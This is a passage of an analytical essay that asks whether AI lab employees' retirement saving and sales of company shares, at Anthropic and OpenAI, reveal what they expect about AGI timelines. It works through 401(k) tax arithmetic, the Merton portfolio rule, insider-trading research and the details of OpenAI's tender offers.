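One objection is that investors who think the markets are wrong may not be able to profit from it. If their bet pays off only when AGI arrives, they will be either dead or too rich for the money to matter. They would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending doesn't change the world's interest rates. Another objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth can mean things nobody can buy today, as well as more of what people already buy. Someone who expects an expensive treatment for ageing in 2040 has a good reason to save for it.

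Later research has weakened the argument. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how bond yields moved after companies released new AI models. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). In a simple version of the standard theory, that would mean investors had lowered their expectations of growth, or of extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity. It would be strange for investors to become more sceptical about AI each time it improved, so the theory may be at fault.

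Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) introduces a newer paper by Maresca, in which households differ from one another. In its model, AGI can push the safe interest rate down to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. About 15 months earlier, Maresca had published a model in which expecting AGI raises interest rates steeply. Since AGI could move rates in either direction, low rates are poor evidence that investors dismiss it, and even weaker evidence about insiders, whose savings are a tiny part of the market.

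### Why a pension account is a weak test

Even people who expect to have no use for money at 65 may have good reasons to save for retirement. The usual American workplace retirement plan is the 401(k). Employees put in part of their pay before income tax, and many employers match some or all of it. Employees pay tax when they take the money out, and normally a 10% penalty as well if they are younger than 59½.

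For example, an employee who pays income tax at 35% keeps 65 cents of each dollar taken as ordinary pay. If they put that dollar in a 401(k) instead, and their employer matches contributions in full, the employer adds another dollar. If they then withdraw both dollars early, they lose 35% to tax and 10% to the penalty, which leaves $1.10, or 69% more than they would have kept from the pay. The match is therefore worth taking even for someone who expects the world to end in five years, provided they can withdraw the money within three years.

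That holds only if the match has vested and the employee can withdraw the money. An employee who loses an unvested match is left with 55 cents, less than the 65 cents from pay. Many plans pay out to people under 59½ only if they leave the job or suffer financial hardship, so someone who stays at a lab until AGI arrives, and expects money to become worthless that day, may never get to spend the savings. Employees can sometimes borrow from the plan instead. A partial match is often enough, since at these tax rates anything above about 18 cents on the dollar makes up for the penalty.

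Contributions beyond the match are a better test. Without a match, a quick withdrawal leaves 55 cents of each dollar, 10 cents less than if the saver had taken the money as pay. Growth inside the account is untaxed until withdrawal, but the investment has to grow more than fourfold before an early withdrawal beats an ordinary investment account with gains taxed at 20%. Someone who plans to leave work for a year can do better by withdrawing then, because their tax rate will be lower. At 20% tax plus the penalty, they keep 70 cents.

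In early 2024 the blogger Jeff Kaufman argued that people with short timelines were often wrong to avoid retirement accounts. He thought that, whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI, they were likely enough to want money in old age that they should plan for it. The money is also easier to withdraw early than people assume. Savers pay income tax on money before putting it in a Roth 401(k), and usually pay none on the growth. After leaving the employer, they can often withdraw their own contributions by first moving the account to a Roth IRA.

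Kaufman also pointed out that American law protects retirement accounts in ways it doesn't protect ordinary savings. Creditors generally can't take a 401(k) after a lawsuit or bankruptcy, and officials often ignore it when deciding whether someone is poor enough for government aid. The second protection could matter a lot if AI takes people's jobs and governments limit support to those with few assets.

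One reply to Kaufman argued that a Roth account could be a costly mistake for someone who expects AI to make their investments rise sharply. Nearly all the money in the account would then be gains, and the saver would owe ordinary income tax and a penalty on any gains withdrawn before age 59½. At the top federal rates, these total 47%, compared with 23.8% tax on gains in an ordinary account. A dollar of gains in an ordinary account would therefore be worth 44% more after tax to someone who withdrew everything before that age. The writer still kept their existing Roth savings as insurance against a collapse in AI progress, but preferred to put new money into pre-tax accounts.

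Kaufman answered with an example of a saver with more modest tax rates who invests $100,000 of pre-tax income, which grows to 2.6 times its value, and then needs $152,000 in cash early. After the withdrawal, a pre-tax 401(k) has $46,000 left, an ordinary account about $16,000 after tax, and a Roth $7,000. So the type of retirement account can matter more than whether the saver uses one at all, and someone with short timelines can reasonably choose a pre-tax 401(k).

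### What people say they do

The best-known people who have stopped saving for retirement because of AI do not work at AI companies. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, said he puts nothing into his 401(k) because he doesn't expect the world to last (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). In the same article, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, said he expected AI to have automated everything by the time he could use a pension, if people were still alive.

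Two years earlier, in 2023, Hendrycks had given a different reason for skipping his 401(k). He told Marketplace, in *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, that he saw a substantial long-term risk of catastrophe and wanted money he could access quickly. That is a reason to save somewhere else rather than to stop saving. His empty 401(k) alone therefore doesn't show whether he expected money to be useless or expected to need it quickly.

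Marketplace also interviewed Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon, who used to work in corporate finance. They had decided not to save for university for their children, who were eight and six. The couple expected AI to be smarter than most people by the time the children grew up. They spent some of the money on an expensive extra holiday. Everyone in the programme who expected an AI revolution admitted they might be wrong.

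Accounts on internet forums are harder to assess. An event organiser in London recalled an AI alignment researcher saying at a party in the summer of 2022 that nobody at their workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The organiser wrote this down later from memory and did not name the employer, which could have been an AI company or a small non-profit. The employees apparently still took the minimum pension, although people retell the story as one about an office without pensions. Taking the minimum makes financial sense in Britain because the employer normally contributes too.

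Several readers of the organiser's account replied that they still paid into their pensions. An Australian reader regretted every dollar they had put into theirs, after new AI models in early 2024 convinced them that long timelines were less likely. In another discussion, an investor with short timelines said they contributed the maximum because untaxed growth could make up for the penalty on withdrawing early. Another person, whose timelines had shortened by about 20 years within a few months, kept saving for retirement but spent more freely on enjoying life, which is roughly the best choice under the two-period model.

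Lab employees have said very little in public about their own pensions. The clearest statement comes from Kokotajlo, who was still at OpenAI when he replied to Kaufman's post in early 2024. Kaufman had warned that retirement accounts don't suit people who will need their money soon. Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his within three years, because he thought there was about a 50% chance of AGI by then. He put the chance at 15% for each of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

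If AGI came within three years, Kokotajlo planned to give away large parts of his savings, some to charities such as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and some to work on making AGI go well. He needed access to the money because he thought it would be most valuable just before AGI arrived, though he didn't say it would be worthless afterwards. His comment shows that at least one insider applied a short timeline to his own finances, although he did not say whether he had a pension account. He was also unusually worried about AI and unusually willing to talk about it, so his plans are weak evidence of what his colleagues did.

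### What Anthropic's staff paid into their pensions

American employers must file public reports on their pension plans every year. Anthropic's figures for 2024 are in the Department of Labor's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025), usually called Form 5500. They cover everyone in the plan, including people who never discuss their pensions online.

At the end of 2024 the plan covered 870 current employees. The form counts everyone eligible to contribute, whether or not they do. Of the 803 accounts with money in them, about 26 belonged to people who had left, so about 777 current employees, or 89%, had money in the plan. Some of the other 11% had probably joined too recently to have made a first contribution.

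This is strong evidence that Anthropic's staff had not given up on pensions, but weak evidence about when they expect AGI. Anthropic enrols new employees automatically and puts 4% of their pay into the plan unless they opt out. Automatic enrolment commonly brings around nine in ten employees into pension plans at ordinary companies too. Anthropic also matches contributions in full up to 4% of pay, and the match vests immediately. Even an employee who expected AGI very soon would have to opt out to avoid contributing, and would lose the match by doing so.

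The invented table in the first section was based on a guess that 20% of people with short timelines stop all pension saving. If most of Anthropic's staff had short timelines in 2024, that guess was probably too high, because only 11% of staff had no account. Some account holders may have stopped paying in, but at least 560 of the 803 accounts were less than a year old, so most account holders had paid in recently.

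Total contributions are more informative than the number of accounts. Employees contributed $11.1 million in 2024, and Anthropic added $6.5 million. The company matches dollar for dollar, so about $6.5 million of the employees' money earned a match. The other $4.6 million, or 41%, earned no match, and unmatched saving makes the least sense for someone who is sure money will soon be useless.

Much of the unmatched saving was probably deliberate, since automatic contributions and the employer match both stop at 4% of pay. But tax law caps the salary on which an employer can base the match, at $345,000 in 2024, so the highest earners can make some unmatched contributions automatically. The total also doesn't show how many people contributed more than the match required. About 350 people contributing $13,000 each beyond the match would account for all of it, even if everyone else contributed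 only enough to get the full match.

Anthropic employees paid in an average of about $13,800 for each retirement account that existed at the end of the year. The legal maximum for people under 50 was $23,000, and many of these employees had worked there for only part of the year. Such generous saving is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that money will soon be worthless, but it is consistent with a belief that AGI will probably arrive by 2030. In the two-period model, a person who sees a 20% chance that savings will matter still saves a third of the normal amount, and a more cautious person saves over 60% of it.

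Few employees seem to have tried to get money out. Anthropic's plan lets them borrow up to $50,000 from their own accounts, but at the end of 2024 employees owed the plan less than $95,000 in total. The plan paid out about $727,000 during the year, or 2% of its year-end assets. New employees also moved $8.7 million into it from previous pension plans. People who change jobs can usually cash out their old pension if they accept the tax and penalty, but these employees kept their savings in a pension. Others may have cashed out before they joined, and Anthropic's figures would not include them.

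Much less is known about OpenAI's staff. MyPlanIQ's *OPENAI 401(K) PLAN Investment Options* lists the funds they can choose, including one for people who plan to retire around 2070, but not how many employees contribute or how much. Such funds are standard in retirement plans, so the fact that OpenAI offers one doesn't show what any employee believes about AGI.

Anthropic's figures are also nearly two years old. Its workforce has grown several times over since then, and AI has improved enough that many people expect AGI sooner than they did. Pensions have become a much smaller part of what its employees own. The average account held about $43,000 at the end of 2024, and now that the company's shares are listed, even the maximum pension contribution is a minor decision for many of them.

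## Why an employee sells or keeps company shares

Many lab employees hold most of their wealth in company shares, so sceptics pay more attention to shares than to pensions. They argue that anyone who expected their employer to build AGI within a few years would expect the shares to become enormously valuable and would keep them all. They conclude that staff who sell don't believe what they say about AGI.

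### Would a believer ever sell?

In September 2023 OpenAI's staff were set to sell shares at a valuation about three times as high as in April. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the labs, wrote about the sale in his newsletter. If a company tripled in value in five months, one reader asked, "you would never sell right?" Another replied that this could be the employees' only chance to sell for a long time. OpenAI also capped profits at the time, so some stakes might already have reached their maximum value. Another reader would have sold a third of the shares even while expecting the company to soar, because the money would be life-changing and the remaining shares could still go up.

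Marcus drew a similar conclusion from departures in August 2024, when he wrote that three recent ones from OpenAI would be "inconceivable" if AGI were near, according to Futurism's *Empty Promises*. But people can leave a lab because they want to build AGI somewhere else. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, and Dario Amodei's AGI forecasts are among the shortest in the industry. Fortune noted in 2024 that the three seemed eligible to sell any remaining OpenAI shares in that year's tender offer, but a sale would not have shown whether they expected AGI soon.

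Anthropic's founders sold shares around the company's stock market listing. In *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, Tangermann (2026) called the sales telling but conceded that outsiders could not determine the founders' motives.

Sceptics assume that the company will win, that its shareholders will get paid and that money will stay useful. They also tend to overlook the share price, which already reflects how likely investors think AGI is. To keep shares because of AGI, an employee has to be more optimistic than the people offering to buy them. Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 if the company builds AGI by 2030 and $50 if it doesn't. If investors put the chance at 30%, they will pay about $335, ignoring interest. An employee who agrees with them gains nothing on average by waiting. One who puts the chance at 60% values the share at $620 and has a reason to keep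 it. One who puts it at 20% values the share at $240 and should sell, even though a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 is still a bold forecast.

Sometimes a seller does doubt the lab's forecasts. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months and publicly urged his former colleagues to sell whenever they could. He thought the company's valuation was unlikely to double after a stock market listing but could plausibly halve. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'I'm just stuck'* that Ho worried cheap competitors would keep catching up, forcing the leading labs to spend ever more on a temporary advantage. He said investors and colleagues were relaxed about this because they expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Ho doesn't expect it soon, because he thinks models are bad at choosing experiments and recognising which results matter. He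 had just started a company to sell labs training data for that kind of work, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

Yet Ho still owned about $700,000 of OpenAI shares, a large part of his wealth, because he couldn't legally sell them until the company went public and the lockup period ended. Anyone who saw only his holdings would have counted him as a believer.

### How much to keep in one company

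Even an employee who expects large gains has a reason to sell, which is that a single company can fail. In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how much of their wealth an investor should put in a risky asset. Elm Wealth's *Merton Share Derivations* (2024) gives his rule as

share of wealth to hold = μ / (γ × σ²).

Here μ is the expected excess return, or how much more the stock should earn each year than a safe investment. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the stock's yearly returns, and σ² is their variance. Risk aversion, γ, measures how fast extra money becomes less useful. It is 1 for a person with logarithmic utility and 2 for the more cautious person in the pension table.

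The rule balances expected return against risk. Putting a fraction k of one's wealth in the stock adds k × μ to the expected return. The risk hurts the investor about as much as losing ½ × γ × k² × σ² of return would. Doubling the holding doubles the added return but quadruples the harm from risk, so beyond some point holding more makes the investor worse off. That point is where μ = γ × k × σ², and solving for k gives the rule.

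Suppose an employee has a risk aversion of 2 and expects the shares to beat a safe investment by 30% a year, with volatility of 80%. The rule gives 0.30 / (2 × 0.64), or 23% of their wealth in company shares. If they expect the shares to beat it by 60% a year, the result is 47%. The table shows how the result changes with risk aversion, with volatility still at 80%.

| Expected excess return per year | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 4 |
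|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 8% | 4% |
| 30% | 47% | 23% | 12% |
| 60% | 94% | 47% | 23% |
| 120% | 188% (borrow to buy more) | 94% | 47% |

Suppose an employee has $2 million, of which $1.9 million, or 95%, is in company shares. If their risk aversion is 2 and they expect the shares to beat a safe investment by 30% a year, they should keep about $470,000 of the shares and sell the other three-quarters, ignoring tax. If they expect a margin of 60%, they should still sell about half. Keeping everything would make sense only if they expected a margin of about 122% a year.

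Unvested shares strengthen the case for selling. If the same employee has another $1 million in unvested shares, their total wealth is $3 million, and at 30% the rule allows them about $700,000 in the company. The shares they can't sell already exceed that, so they should sell all the others. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026) warns staff that their income, unvested shares and savings may all depend on one company. Aspiriant manages money, so it gains when employees have cash to invest, but the arithmetic supports its advice.

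The rule gives a much larger percentage of wealth for a broad index fund. The lecture notes *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* use an excess return of 8% and volatility of 20% for the American stock market. With a risk aversion of 2, the rule gives 0.08 / (2 × 0.04), or 100%. So a person who should keep only 23% of their wealth in lab stock that they expect to return 30% a year could reasonably put all of it in an index fund with a much lower expected return, if that were their only risky investment.

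Price rises also lead to sales. Suppose an employee holds 47% of their wealth in the company, as the rule recommends, and the share price triples. The shares now make up 73% of their wealth. If the employee's expectations for future returns haven't changed, they should sell about a third of the shares to get back to 47%. An employee may therefore sell after a record rise without having changed their view of the company.

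Elm Wealth treats the rule as a rough guide because the rule assumes that prices move in many small steps and that investors can adjust their holdings continuously. Neither assumption suits a private AI lab, where staff wait months for a chance to sell and the company's future may depend on a few large events. A single bet with two outcomes may describe the shares better. Suppose they have a 20% chance of rising tenfold and an 80% chance of becoming worthless. On average their value doubles, but a person with logarithmic utility should put only 11% of their wealth in them. If the chance of a tenfold rise is 50%, the shares end up worth five times as much on average, and the same person should still put in only 44%.

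People who plan to give their money away can reasonably take more risk. If a cause already receives hundreds of millions of dollars, one donor's second million may do nearly as much good as the first, so that donor has almost no reason to avoid risk. This is less true when many colleagues support the same cause with the same company's shares, because a crash in the share price would shrink all their gifts at once.

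### Taxes, houses and the fear of a bubble

Staff may have to sell shares to pay the income tax they owe when shares vest, but taxes can also give them a reason to wait. American law taxes gains at a lower rate once the owner has held the shares for more than a year. At the top federal rates, waiting saves 17 cents on each dollar of gain, or $170,000 on $1 million. Someone who turns down an early chance to sell may be waiting for the lower rate.

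Employees at ordinary companies also sell their shares readily. Many American employers let staff buy company shares at a discount. Fidelity, which administers these purchase plans, studied more than 365,000 workers over three years, and half of those in the plans sold all their shares in that time (PLANADVISER). Workers under 40 and those with large discounts were the most likely to sell (BenefitsPRO, 2017). The cash can help with other expenses. But these shares are usually a small part of a person's wealth. A lab employee who could buy a house with the proceeds, and who would lose most of their wealth if the share price crashed, has a stronger reason to sell.

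Lab staff also know that a chance to sell can disappear. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman while the company was finalizing a tender offer that valued it at about $86 billion. By the next day, three former employees who had planned to sell said they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). Anyone who remembers that weekend has a reason to sell at the next opportunity, whatever they think of the company's research.

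By August 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs were repeatedly asking their financial advisers what would happen to their wealth if the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. The News International's *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (2026) reports that many were diversifying their investments. Staff who hire advisers probably worry more about their wealth than their colleagues do. They could also fear a bubble and still expect AGI soon, since investors can pay too much for shares in a company whose technology works.

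### How short timelines can push either way

Some people have a reason to sell because they expect AGI soon. Suppose a share that sells for $1 today will be worth $20 if the company builds AGI, but AGI will make most things so cheap that an extra dollar will be worth only as much to the share's owner as 2 cents is today. Even if AGI is certain, keeping the share is worth only 40 cents to the owner, who does better to sell it and spend the dollar now.

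Employees who plan to donate may also be in a hurry. Kokotajlo, for example, planned to give away much of his savings before AGI arrived. An employee who wants to fund safety research has to give early enough for someone to do it before AGI arrives. If they expect AGI in 2028, a donation in 2030 is too late, even if the shares are worth ten times as much by then.

Other believers doubt that shareholders will be paid, for instance because they expect a rival to win or a government to take over the labs. In the example above, a person who wants money for political influence might value a dollar after AGI at 50 cents, so the $20 share would be worth $10 to them if payment were certain. If they think the chance of payment is only 5%, the share is worth 50 cents to them, and they should sell as well.

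The same forecast can also justify holding. People who fear being left in a permanent underclass may want as large a stake as possible in the company that replaces their labour. Company shares are normally bad insurance for an employee, who can lose their job and savings at the same time. AI researchers are unusual because their company may prosper by automating their work, so their shares could soar just as their salary disappears. In an AI crash, though, they could still lose both their job and their savings.

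### What share trades reveal at other companies

Economists have long studied whether employees' trades predict how a company's shares will perform, but no such research exists on AI labs. American law requires senior managers, directors and large shareholders to report their trades. *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (Lakonishok and Lee, 2001) covers more than a million of these trades from 1975 to 1995. Managers sold about $8.0 billion of shares a year and bought about $1.7 billion.

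Shares in companies whose managers had bought heavily over six months returned 7.8 percentage points more over the next year than shares in companies whose managers had sold heavily. The gap fell to 4.8 points after adjusting for company size and share price relative to book value. Nearly all the predictive power came from purchases. Small companies' shares earned about 7 points more than otherwise expected after at least three managers had traded large amounts, with almost all of them buying. Equally heavy selling did not predict poor returns. Lakonishok and Lee concluded that sales to spread risk outweigh those based on private knowledge. Other researchers have found informative sales only in narrow cases, such as some that executives scheduled in advance in the early 2000s.

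Investors could learn little even from managers' purchases at the largest companies, where shares that managers had mostly sold did, if anything, slightly better afterwards. Lakonishok and Lee thought managers at a big technology company such as Microsoft were much less likely to know something the market didn't. Anthropic is now among the largest companies by value, but its staff probably had a bigger advantage over investors when it was private and published little about its finances.

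Ordinary employees can be well informed too. In *Information distribution within firms* (2003), the accounting researchers Steven Huddart and Mark Lang studied how more than 50,000 employees at seven companies exercised their stock options. When exercise was low, after adjusting for other influences, the shares returned 10% more over the next six months than when it was high. Junior employees' decisions were at least as informative as those of senior staff. People often exercise options to sell the shares, so this is some evidence that selling can be informative. But the signal was how far the overall rate of exercise differed from usual, rather than any one person's decision. At a lab, unusually low participation in a tender offer would therefore be more informative than news that hundreds of people had sold.

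Employees who buy shares with their own money give a clearer signal. For *Do non-executive employees have information?* (2010), the finance researchers Ilona Babenko and Rik Sen collected data on employee purchase plans at 411 American companies. They expected ordinary employees' purchases to be more informative than executives', because individual mistakes average out across thousands of people and employees have no reason to buy for show when nobody publishes their trades. The published version, *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (2016), found that the quarter of companies where staff bought the most outperformed the quarter where they bought the least by 10% over the following year. The pattern was stronger at companies that outsiders found hard to assess, which suggests that purchases by staff at a secretive lab would be worth noticing.

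Vacca (2026) found a similar pattern among employees who bought call options on their own company, a riskier bet that pays off only if the share price rises above a set level before a deadline. The shares beat the market by more than 0.6 percentage points in the week after the purchases, most of which were made by rank-and-file staff. A Norwegian study of trades from 1997 to 2014, summarised by Alpha Architect, found that executives below the top level earned unusually high returns when they bought their employer's shares, but not when they bought others in the same industry. They apparently knew about their own company but not about where the industry was going. A lab employee may likewise know that the next model is good without knowing when anyone will build AGI.

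Failing to buy or sell is harder to interpret. *Money Left on the Table* reports that only 30% of employees joined share purchase plans, though the average employee could have made a sure $3,079 a year by buying at a discount and reselling immediately. If most people pass up a sure profit, some lab staff probably keep their shares because they never get round to selling. Employees also copy one another. In American purchase plans, they are more likely to sell quickly when nearby colleagues do, so sales in one office are not independent evidence of what each seller expects.

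People can also keep too much of their employer's stock because it has done well. The economist Shlomo Benartzi found in 2001 that employees put more of their pension savings into company shares after the price had risen. *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock* (Madrian, Metrick and colleagues, 2004) reports the same effect among 94,191 members of pension plans. Yet in Benartzi's sample of 142 companies, how much employees put into company shares didn't predict how the shares later performed. Lab employees have watched their shares multiply in value within a few years, so some who keep them may be assuming the rise will continue.

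Buying more shares, or deliberately turning down a good chance to sell, is still stronger evidence of confidence than selling is of doubt. Someone with 95% of their wealth in one company who declines an offer is taking more risk than the Merton rule recommends, and few people do that without expecting large gains. But the research measures whether trades predict share prices over the next week, six months or year. An OpenAI engineer who rejects a tender offer because they expect a listing at twice the price next spring may still think AGI is 30 years away.

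## What OpenAI staff sold, and when

OpenAI has let its staff sell shares more often than Anthropic has. Early employees and investors at the two companies had taken out an estimated $14 billion by June 2026, of which more than $9 billion went to OpenAI's employees in at least eight sales, according to figures from the news site The Information that Wilson cites. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion more from current and former staff, bringing their total to more than $16 billion. Carta, a company that keeps share records for start-ups, counted about $1.7 billion of sales by staff at private companies in all of 2025. That figure evidently leaves out OpenAI, whose staff sold nearly four times as much in October 2025 alone.

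Details are public for only some of the sales.

| Date | Buyer | Valuation of OpenAI | Amount | Cap per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Investors led by Thrive Capital | $86 billion | Not public | Not public |
| Late 2024 | SoftBank | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | $10 million |
| Spring 2025 | SoftBank | Not public | About $240 million | Not public |
| Mid-2025 | SoftBank | $300 billion | $1 billion | Not public |
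| October 2025 | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 million |
| August 2026 | OpenAI itself | $852 billion | About $7 billion | Not public |

### The board crisis and the rules for former staff

Altman's firing in November 2023 endangered the sale at an $86 billion valuation. The Information reported that the sale looked safe again by the following night, because staff were working to bring back Altman and Brockman, who had resigned within hours of the firing. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Anyone with shares to sell had money at stake, though many surely had other reasons for wanting him back. The sale closed in February 2024 at the planned price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

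At that time OpenAI made it harder for former employees to sell than for current ones, and it penalised those who had joined a competitor. After criticism, it told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers. Under the old rules, an employee who lost faith in OpenAI and left for a rival might not have been able to sell, while a colleague who had the same doubts but stayed could. The early sales therefore probably underrepresented the people who doubted the company most.

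SoftBank's purchase in late 2024 came after the change, but it still favoured current staff. Goldman (2024) reports in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that about 400 people could take part, all of whom had received their stock units more than two years earlier. SoftBank agreed to buy at most $1.6 billion of the $2 billion in eligible shares, at $210 a share. Each eligible current employee could sell up to $10 million, while former employees were guaranteed sales of only $2 million if the offer was oversubscribed.

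Large-scale selling at OpenAI is recent. Mascarenhas reports in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* that staff sold nearly $3 billion of shares between 2021 and the spring of 2025, including about $240 million that SoftBank had just bought from a small group. If SoftBank also got most of what it offered to buy in late 2024, all the other sales, including the one that valued the company at $86 billion, came to little more than $1 billion.

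SoftBank then bought $1 billion of employee shares at a valuation of $300 billion, possibly including the $240 million. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reports that talks on that deal began before anyone was discussing a sale at $500 billion. Within months, colleagues were selling at a price about two-thirds higher. The people who sold at $300 billion either needed the cash or did not see the rise coming, even though they were current or former employees, so it would be odd to treat their sales as an informed judgement about AI in 2030.

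### October 2025

The October 2025 sale is the best documented. Reports from the time agree that it valued OpenAI at $500 billion, not the $400 billion given in some accounts. These reports include CNBC's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (Sigalos, 2025) and a Reuters story carried by RTÉ, *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*.

OpenAI chose the date of the sale and had a business reason for holding it. Meta was offering OpenAI researchers enormous salaries, and several had left. AP News' *OpenAI now worth $500 billion* (2025) describes the sale as a way to retain employees. The timing doesn't show that staff were disappointed with GPT-5, although negotiations became public shortly after its release that August.

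More than 600 current and former employees sold shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by The Currency as *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the $6.6 billion total. The other sellers, at least 525 people, averaged at most about $8.3 million each. Most sellers therefore stayed well below the cap, although nobody has reported whether they wanted to keep shares or had no more to sell.

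OpenAI tripled its previous $10 million cap because investors asked it to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Under the old cap, the 75 could have sold at most $750 million in total, so the higher cap added at least $1.5 billion, or 23% of all sales. That increase could have happened without anyone at OpenAI changing their mind about AGI or the company.

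Many of the sellers had never had a chance to sell before. CNBC reported that employees must have held their shares for more than two years, while Clark had said they must have worked at OpenAI for two years. By CNBC's account, someone who received shares in April 2023 could not sell to SoftBank in 2024 and had to wait until October 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose about seventeenfold over those two and a half years, so that person could easily have had nearly all their wealth in OpenAI.

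The amounts don't show what fraction of their shares people sold. For someone with $35 million of shares, selling $30 million is close to a full exit. Someone with $100 million who sells the same amount still has $70 million in OpenAI, which is probably a larger fraction of their wealth than the Merton rule recommends. Some people who reached the cap had shares left over, which they put into charitable accounts. Someone who still holds many shares may have wanted to sell nearly all of them but been prevented by the cap.

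OpenAI also gives staff new shares quickly. Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that stock pay averaged that amount for each of about 4,000 employees. The total is about $6 billion a year, nearly as much as staff sold in October 2025, so employees can sell billions of dollars of shares without reducing their combined stake by much. Altman, whose forecasts get the most attention, owned no equity in OpenAI, according to Fore, so he had no shares to sell.

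### The $3.7 billion left unsold

OpenAI had been willing to let staff sell more than the $6.6 billion they sold. Before the sale closed, Channelchek's *OpenAI Expands Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500B Valuation* reported that the company had raised the limit from $6 billion to $10.3 billion. That report concerns this offer alone, and CNBC also compared the $6.6 billion with the $10.3 billion limit. On those figures, staff sold 64% of what they were allowed to, leaving $3.7 billion unsold. A later summary, The Decoder's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after secondary share sale*, refers to more than $10 billion approved "so far", which could mean a running total over several years.

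Insiders told CNBC that the shortfall was a sign of employees' confidence in the company, and they may be right. The investors who asked for a higher cap presumably wanted to buy more shares, so a lack of buyers probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

The basis for the $10.3 billion is less clear. Personal caps of $30 million for 600 people would add up to $18 billion, so it wasn't the total of those caps. OpenAI may have added up the shares that eligible people owned, counting no more than $30 million for each person. Or it may have picked a round ceiling high enough that staff could have sold every share they were allowed to without reaching it.

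Even if the $10.3 billion was the value of all eligible shares, a take-up of 64% doesn't show how many people refused to sell. Everyone might have sold 64% of what they could, which would look like ordinary diversification. Or people with 64% of the eligible shares might have sold all of them while the rest sold nothing, and only then would there be a large group of people who refused to sell.

The number of refusers depends on how many people could have sold. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in late 2023, and some former staff also held shares, so perhaps 800 to 1,000 people were eligible. If about 600 of them sold, that is between 60% and 75%. The invented table in the first section assumed that at least 90% would sell, which may be too high. If 40% of believers and 20% of doubters declined to sell, the likelihood ratio would still be 2, but if 32% and 28% did, it would be about 1.1.

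Staff who declined to sell have done well so far. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, or $730 billion without the new money, so existing shares had risen by at most 46% since October 2025. By November 2026 investors were investing at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Shares that someone sold for $30 million in October 2025 would by then have been worth up to about $64 million, allowing for the new shares OpenAI had issued to investors.

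That doesn't make selling a mistake. Under the Merton rule, an employee who expected the shares to double in a year, with the same 80% volatility and risk aversion of 2 as in the earlier examples, should have kept about three-quarters of their wealth in OpenAI. If they had 95% of their wealth there, they should still have sold some shares, even though their forecast turned out to be about right.

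Hundreds of long-serving OpenAI staff sold shares in October 2025, so they cannot all have been so sure of AGI and of the company's victory that they would refuse any price. The amount sold is also hard to reconcile with a general rush to sell, unless the $10.3 billion limit was well above what staff could have sold.

The sale fits several other beliefs equally well. A seller who expected AGI in 2028 might still have sold to buy a house, or because they thought Google would build it. Another might have thought the forecast was nonsense and been glad to sell to people who believed it. Nobody has published a list of the people who declined to sell or a survey of what the sellers thought about AGI, so the totals don't show how many sellers held each view.

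### The 2026 buyback and the delayed listing

In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. In June, when OpenAI was planning the offer, Wilson had given the valuation as $730 billion. The price per share is the same in both cases, because the $852 billion includes the $122 billion raised in March and the $730 billion does not.

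Less is public about this sale than about the one in October. The number of sellers, the cap and the amount staff could have sold are not public. The price is also harder to interpret, because it was the same as in March and no outside investor was paying it. By November the shares were worth up to 47% more. If OpenAI kept its two-year rule, people such as Andrew Ho, who had stayed only eight months, could not sell in the buyback.

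Staff had to weigh the offer against a stock market listing whose date kept changing. OpenAI filed confidentially for the listing in June, and within weeks The New York Times reported that the company might delay it because technology stocks were volatile. On 19 August, soon after news of the buyback, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner (PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026)).

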